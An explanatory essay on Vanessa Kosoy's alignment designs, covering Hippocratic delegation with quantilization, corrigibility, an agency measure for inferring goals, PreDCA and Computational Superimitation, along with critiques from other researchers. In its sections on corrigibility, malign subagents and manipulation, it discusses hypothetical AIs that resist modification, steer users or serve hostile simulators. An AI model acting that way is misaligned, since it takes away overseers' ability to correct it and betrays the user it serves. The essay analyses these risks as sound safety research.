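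An earlier summary by Byrnes started with a user who was 99% confident of *eventual* success. Kosoy pointed out that people typically want an AI's help with tasks they would probably fail at alone. If a user expects a 70% chance of eventual failure and the AI chooses from the best 5%, the bound is $0.7/0.05=14$, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. This matters because most apparent successes may be false. If a user working alone would truly succeed 1% of the time and get a corrupted report of success 4% of the time, four out of five reports of success would be false, and an AI that selected for such reports would mostly select corruption.

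The same user may have only a 0.1% chance of failing this week, which makes the bound $0.001/0.05$, or 2%. If the user reports a better outlook at the end of the week, the improvement is probably genuine, because the user is probably uncorrupted. The AI can do another round as long as the user still doesn't expect to fail soon.

Over twenty such rounds, the chance of corruption could reach $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, so each round must improve the user's chance of success enough to outweigh the added risk. If that chance starts at 30%, a round with a 2% risk of corruption is worthwhile if it raises the chance to more than about 30.6% when nothing goes wrong. If it starts at 90%, the round has to raise it to nearly 92%. If it starts above 98%, even certain success wouldn't justify the risk, so the AI has to choose less selectively or delegate. If twenty rounds raise an uncorrupted user's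 chance from 30% to 90%, the overall chance of success is at least about 60%, twice what the user would have had alone.

Choosing from the best 5% of twenty-week plans would carry a similar risk, up to about 40%, but the AI would make only one selection instead of twenty. Kosoy's method therefore allows far more optimisation for about the same risk, provided each new report is honest and accurate.

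### What the user must get right

Kosoy describes this as progress in removing assumptions. An early version of delegation required that the user be more likely to take the best action than any other. Delegative Reinforcement Learning required only that the user sometimes take the best action and never enter a trap. HTDL also allows a user who might enter a trap, as long as they can estimate the risk.

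The estimate must be accurate, because quantilization multiplies any error in it. A user who always underrates slow-acting dangers might report a 0.1% chance of failing this week when the true figure is 3%. The AI would then calculate a risk of at most 2%, when the true limit is 60%. Kosoy suggests that more information from the user or stronger assumptions, such as that the user is roughly rational, could improve the guarantee. HTDL is still an outline without a full proof.

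Byrnes thinks the design would be safe if its predictions were accurate enough, but doubts that a simple learning algorithm could make them. For example, if the user is about to write down a new idea about AI alignment, the AI must already have come up with the idea independently and worked through its consequences to predict how the user will later judge it. Byrnes thinks this would take the kind of active planning that makes him worry about regret bounds. Kosoy agreed that such planning is necessary, but saw it as something to formalise within the theory rather than a reason to abandon the approach.

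### Objections to quantilizing the user's policy

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, asked whether sampling from the user's policy limits the AI to things the user would do. Kosoy answered that it obviously does, and that this is a tradeoff for safety. Even if the user could take any single action, some sequences of actions are so unlikely that the AI will never follow them. But HTDL only shows that an AI can follow the Hippocratic principle and still be useful. The principle allows any policy that meets the condition, and a cleverer policy might do better.

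Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, worried that the AI could improve on the user only by going through situations that people recognise as good. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that people think are bad. A program restricted to moves that people like might still beat every human player, but Steiner suspected that many of its moves would be good for reasons people had misunderstood. People's judgements would then be a poor guide to what the program was doing.

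Kosoy replied that the user can have good reason to trust a move they don't understand, such as knowing that an exhaustive search of the possible continuations produced it. The AI can therefore help by running computations for the user, as in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, though Kosoy needs infra-Bayesianism to describe a user who is uncertain about the results of those computations. In chess, each round of HTDL would look for a position that the user considers good but would need luck to reach. The AI would then play much better than the user but worse than an unrestricted program. Kosoy accepted that a Hippocratic AI might not be able to compete with an unrestricted, unaligned one, but thought it might be good enough.

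Steiner also objected to repeating quantilization. He imagined an AI whose goal is to turn off the stars. The user would almost never do this, so a single choice from the user's policy is very unlikely to lead there. But the AI could repeatedly choose steps that each bring it slightly closer to its goal and look like something the user might do. If it chooses from the best 5% ten times, a sequence of steps can become up to $20^{10}$ (about ten trillion) times as likely as under the user's policy.

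Kosoy answered that the AI in HTDL has no long-term goal of its own. In each round it looks only for a plan that the user will rate highly at the end of that round. Steiner accepted this, but noted that the approach depends heavily on the user's estimates. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, he wrote that the timelines get around the problem by relying on the human "as an oracle for expected utility".

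The difficulty is then whether the user is well calibrated. After ten rounds, the user may be in a situation they would almost never have reached alone, so their experience may be a poor guide to how likely they are to fail there. The $\varepsilon/\varphi$ bound still holds, but only for the true $\varepsilon$, and the AI has to rely entirely on the user's report for that value.

### Correcting the AI

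*Corrigibility* usually means that an AI doesn't resist when its designers try to modify it. Kosoy sees a paradox in this. Designers want to modify an AI because they may have made mistakes in building it. But if a mistake could ruin the AI's alignment, it could also ruin its corrigibility. Kosoy concludes that corrigibility is well defined only relative to an assumption about which parts of the design are free of mistakes.

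Kosoy considers corrigibility neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An AI could in theory resist some modifications and still always do the right thing, though in practice Kosoy would regard resistance as a very serious warning sign. A corrigible AI could also cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed a problem. To avoid this, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stronger variant called shutdown instructability, which they show is enough to prevent harm to the user and ensure appropriate shutdown behaviour.

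The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI has some reliable information about the user's policy and preferences. This information can be incomplete, which is a reason to want to improve the AI later. The AI may resist a modification only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless. Resistance that looks beneficial on average isn't enough, because gains in one universe don't cancel losses in another. If the modification is beneficial and the AI's information is reliable, the AI can't be that confident.

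Kosoy's example is an HTDL system that its designers want to replace with a Hippocratic version of CIRL. To resist, the old system would need a plan that stays close to what the user might do anyway and ends with the user reporting a better outlook. Kosoy thinks such a plan is unlikely to exist. Unlike the old system, the replacement would not depend on the user's own forecasts, but it would need a sophisticated model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

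## Inferring the user's goals from how the user decides

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises an objection to any method that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour, including CIRL. An observer sees only the person's policy, and many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it produce the same policy. The user who takes the slow route may prefer it, may plan poorly, or may hate it and habitually choose whatever they like least.

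Any policy fits a contrived goal that gives a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the user does and 0 for anything else. By that standard the user never makes a mistake, so an AI that adopted the goal would copy all their errors. More data can't refute it, because it fits whatever the user does. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. A complete explanation of a policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so the true explanation can't be much simpler than the policy, and the contrived explanation is about as simple as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about how people's errors relate to their values, and can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone.

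### The agency measure

Kosoy argues that behaviour can reveal a goal if it takes enough intelligence to pursue that goal so well. The *agency measure* scores how far the pursuit of a simple goal explains a policy $\pi$:

$$g(\pi)=\max_{\zeta,U}\left[\min_{\pi'}C(\pi')-C(U)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\Vert\,\zeta)\right]$$

Here $U$ is a utility function, $\zeta$ is a prior, and $C$ is complexity in bits. The minimum is over every policy $\pi'$ whose expected utility under $U$ and $\zeta$ is at least as high as that of $\pi$. The last term is a penalty for replacing a default prior $\zeta_0$, which favours simple hypotheses, with $\zeta$. We take the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$, subtract the complexity of the goal and prior, and look for the goal and prior that maximise the difference.

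Suppose a goal and prior together take 200 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that achieves the goal as well as the user takes 1,000 bits. The score is the difference, 800 bits. The contrived goal has to include a description of everything the user would do, so it takes about 1,000 bits and scores about zero. A rock also scores about zero because, for any goal, a trivial policy does as well as the rock. Kosoy accepts that there is no sensible way to assign goals to a rock.

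"Do whatever best achieves this goal" is a short description of a policy, so it may seem strange that a 200-bit goal can require a 1,000-bit policy. Kosoy's first solution was to include computation in $C$ by adding the logarithm of the running time. A brute-force search through $2^{800}$ candidate policies then adds about 800 bits to $C$, as much as writing 800 bits into the program. Kosoy later noticed that the measure also works without this term if the prior covers all computable worlds, because no program can compute the best policy for such a prior. But a reader pointed out that a short program could still come close to the best policy by searching for an extremely long time, so a very capable agent might get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and regards the version without the running-time term as a toy model.

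David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, challenged the measure with a version of the original objection. He argued that one can turn any policy into a reward function that rewards exactly that policy, and a small wrapper program can turn the reward function back into the policy, so the policy is never much more complex than the reward function. Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward function, which is why it scores about zero. With a reward for winning at chess, the wrapper would have to find winning moves, which takes either a long program or a lot of computation. The policy can then be much more complex than the goal, as a high score requires.

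Kosoy's measure still relies on Occam's razor, but a goal scores higher for being simple compared with the skill needed to achieve it, rather than for being part of the shortest explanation. Only success counts toward the score. Using this measure amounts to assuming that users try to achieve their goals and partly succeed, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. This assumption rules out the perverse driver, which no observation could do.

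For PreDCA, Kosoy used a related score that asks how likely a randomly chosen policy is to do as well as the agent. The score depends on the distribution from which the random policy is drawn. Suppose 1,000 bits describe a user who makes a million yes-or-no choices. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, the chance of matching the user exactly is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The contrived goal then gets a million bits of credit with a penalty of only 1,000, so it easily outscores other goals. If the random policies come from a prior that favours short programs, the chance is about $2^{-1{,}000}$ and the contrived goal's net score is about zero. Kosoy's 2023 variants use a prior of this kind.

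### Treating people as imperfect agents

A perfect agent has an infinite score, because no policy that a computer could run does as well. A person's score is finite, and several goals may score close to the maximum. Kosoy suspects that the AI can choose among these goals arbitrarily, or choose cautiously enough that the result is acceptable under all of them.

Many people doubt that humans have a utility function, because experiments in behavioural economics show people choosing inconsistently, some psychological theories describe a mind as several agents, and preferences change over time. Kosoy attributes these apparent inconsistencies to limited resources, noise, and errors that become negligible as an agent gets more time or resources. The main evidence in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and usually change it once they learn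 about it.

This helps with systematic errors, which the measure could otherwise count as values. Suppose the goal of staying healthy takes 200 bits to specify. The user neglects slow-acting dangers, so a 900-bit policy would keep them just as healthy, and the goal scores 700. A goal that ignores slow-acting harm takes 210 bits, but the user pursues it so well that only a 1,000-bit policy can match them, so it scores 790. The AI would conclude that the user doesn't mind being poisoned slowly. But a policy covers every possible history, including those in which the user reads the evidence about asbestos. If they would then have it removed from their house, the second goal fits their policy badly and its score falls, provided the prior gives such histories enough weight. The AI would still misread a user who would dismiss the evidence.

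Kosoy also argues, more philosophically, that words like "aligned" and "safe" only make sense if people have values, at least approximately. Anyone who asks which AI we should build has therefore already adopted a model in which we choose according to our values. Kosoy compares values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers can use even though it has no exact definition, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

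I find the comparison only partly convincing.

A powerful AI could magnify a small error about someone's values, whereas astronomers rarely need to locate the sun's centre to the nearest millimetre. Kosoy says that the theory may need extending to cover minds made of several agents and preferences that change, or that the agents may cooperate so well that they act as one. Dialogic Reinforcement Learning had a separate player for the user at each moment, but the proposals that infer goals from decisions return to a single utility function.

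### Finding the user

To apply the measure, the AI needs the user's whole policy, including what the user would do in situations that never arise. It also needs to distinguish the user from the rest of the world. If engineers attach sensors to the user's muscles, the AI might learn to serve whatever controls the sensor readings.

Kosoy's solution uses *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An ordinary learning agent's hypotheses describe what it will observe after each of its own actions. In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a hypothesis instead describes the physical world and the results of computations together, without giving the agent a special place. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if physical events depend on the program's output, as when a robot would move left if the output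 were 0 and right if it were 1. A person also counts as a program, so the AI can find the person within a hypothesis and examine their entire policy.

Martín Soto, an alignment researcher, objected that this test really detects whether the universe contains information about a program's output. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in some axioms, and another tries to show that they are consistent. If the universe runs only one, it still contains information about what the other would find. Kosoy replied that the test wouldn't find a person in a computer that happens to yield the same final answer as that person, because a person produces many outputs over time and the computer doesn't contain information about all of them.

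In April 2022, Kosoy used these tools in a proposal called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). A *precursor* is an agent who could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Under each hypothesis, the AI finds its precursors, classifies them, and adopts the combined goals of the human ones.

The classification is a defence against hypotheses in which hostile beings simulate the AI. Such a hypothesis can be simpler than a full description of the real world, so an AI that favours simple hypotheses may give it substantial weight. Under that hypothesis, the simulators would be precursors, and the AI might serve them. PreDCA discards any hypothesis with a malign precursor, but Kosoy had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. The classifier would need a rough model of human brains.

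Kosoy soon added a way to pick out one user, and in 2023 presented the revised design as Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI:

1. finds all the agents;
2. identifies the user among them, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one;
3. infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, judging outcomes under each hypothesis by the utility function of the user it identified there. In a more elaborate version, the possible users bargain over improvements to this policy. These steps specify what the AI should maximise, but Kosoy leaves open how a practical algorithm could approximate this.

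The AI identifies the user by close two-way contact. It starts up in a room where the user can read everything it prints and it can watch the user through a camera. One can measure this contact by imagining that one agent's action is replaced with a random one, then calculating how much the other agent's observations would reveal about that random action. Someone in another city might eventually affect the AI and be affected by it, but that contact would be slower and carry less information. The threshold for counting as an agent also has to be right, or the AI might identify a fly in the room as the user.

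### Why only the earlier user counts

The same causal analysis shows when the AI begins to influence the user, and the AI takes its goals only from the user as they were before that moment. If it later showed them a film that made them want option B, it would change what they want but not the utility function it is maximising, so it has no incentive to make the user easier to satisfy. Unlike the protection in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, this one doesn't depend on the user recognising the film as manipulative.

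The AI has to reconstruct the earlier user from present evidence, and a reader asked what would happen if someone destroyed or faked that evidence. The AI would gain nothing by doing so, because it judges each plan by the goals the user actually had under each hypothesis, but an outsider could still mislead it. Soto thought that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would usually find other evidence of the truth, but the reader doubted that enough would always survive.

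Relying on the earlier user needn't prevent legitimate changes of mind, since that user may have wanted to keep learning and act on what they learned. But once the AI is confident about the user's goals, it defers to the user only as far as those goals require. Kosoy suggests adding the Hippocratic principle to prevent catastrophic mistakes from ignorance.

### Doing better than the user

*Superimitation* means pursuing another agent's goals more effectively than that agent does. Better inference alone isn't enough, because the AI could infer a perfect agent's goals most accurately but couldn't improve on that agent's decisions. The AI could improve on an imperfect agent's decisions, but errors in inferring the goals may cancel out its greater skill.

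Kosoy wants the AI to think better than the user, in addition to any advantage it has in sensors or ways to act. In the proposed model, both are *metacognitive agents*, which can run programs and observe their results as well as act on the outside world, but the AI has faster hardware and can run computations that the user can't. If the user can compare ten routes before leaving home, the AI might compare a million and choose the best one by the user's own standards. It treats the user's choice as good *for someone with that much computing power*, and works out which choice would best serve the same goals with more.

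### Whether behaviour determines the goal

This works only if different goals that explain the user's policy equally well agree about what the AI should do. Kosoy conjectured in 2023 that if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then near any given history the two functions differ at most in scale and zero point.

The conjecture is false as stated. If an agent never presses a certain button, we can change its utility function so that every history after pressing the button is worth 0, the minimum, and its policy will still be optimal. Kosoy acknowledged the counterexample and proposed several repairs, such as letting utility depend only on observations, or requiring the agent to act optimally even after actions it would never take. It's unclear how to extend the second repair to imperfect agents. Another option is to compare the two utility functions only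 along the agent's actual policy, but Kosoy warned that this might not be enough for superimitation. An AI more capable than the user will have reason to do things the user never would, and the user's policy may provide the least evidence about their goals in those cases.

### Values that the framework could not express

Infra-Bayesian physicalism originally included a *monotonicity principle*, under which running an additional computation could never make things worse. The framework treats conscious experiences as computations, so an AI built on it couldn't count a simulation of someone suffering as bad, though most users would. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

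Kosoy outlined a more promising solution in 2024. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gave new definitions that remove the requirement, and Kosoy now describes the problem as seemingly solved. This is the clearest recent advance for Physicalist Superimitation, because it removes a reason to think that the AI couldn't represent human values even if it inferred them correctly.

### Whether the AI and the user would agree

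Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's beliefs. The AI must therefore not adopt hypotheses the user would reject, such as one in which it serves hostile simulators. Kosoy's *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture* is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

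Ordinary learning agents can disagree about whether they are in a simulation. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to simulate her point of view, so she will find it more plausible that she is in a simulation. But if Alice watches Bob closely, a convincing simulation of what she sees must also simulate Bob. If both are physicalist agents, Bob should also expect to find himself in that simulation, so both should find it similarly plausible. If the AI is Alice and the user is Bob, any simulation that could fool the AI would also contain the user, still in close contact with the AI, so the AI would still serve the right person. Kosoy came to think PreDCA's classifier was unnecessary because of this argument.

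The conjecture has no proof. A simulator might fool the AI with a rough copy of the user that doesn't count as an agent, in which case the AI would need to recognise rough copies too. It's also unclear whether people are physicalist agents, or how closely an AI's prior would resemble a person's. A difference in priors matters little if the AI can learn from its mistakes, but it could be decisive when there are traps. The conjecture may also hold only for agents with similar goals. The argument might then be circular, because the AI needs the right beliefs to find the user's goals.

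### Malign subagents

Kosoy argued that the AI's hypotheses completely determine its actions, so a subagent with its own goals could take control only by being part of a hypothesis. Soto pointed out that a real AI can't consider every hypothesis and would need complicated shortcuts to update its beliefs. A malign subagent could arise in the code for those shortcuts and steer the AI towards a hypothesis that misrepresents the user in a subtle but important way.

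Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least had good reason to conjecture, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than arbitrary shortcuts. Soto accepted this, but another commenter objected that the proposal then assumes away the usual problem of malign subagents and deals only with the special case of simulators. The objection fairly describes the current state of the work. Such a convergence theorem would answer Soto, but nobody has one for hypotheses rich enough to describe a person and the world around them.

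Kosoy's 2025 papers are about learning theory rather than inferring goals. They include the regret bounds with Appel and a form of online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request for the research group CORAL, Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation "one candidate approach" and lists the group's priorities as learning from structured environments, metacognitive agents, and interactions between agents. Progress on metacognitive agents would help formalise the AI's advantage over the user, and better learning theory could eventually supply the algorithm that Kosoy assumes in the reply to Soto.
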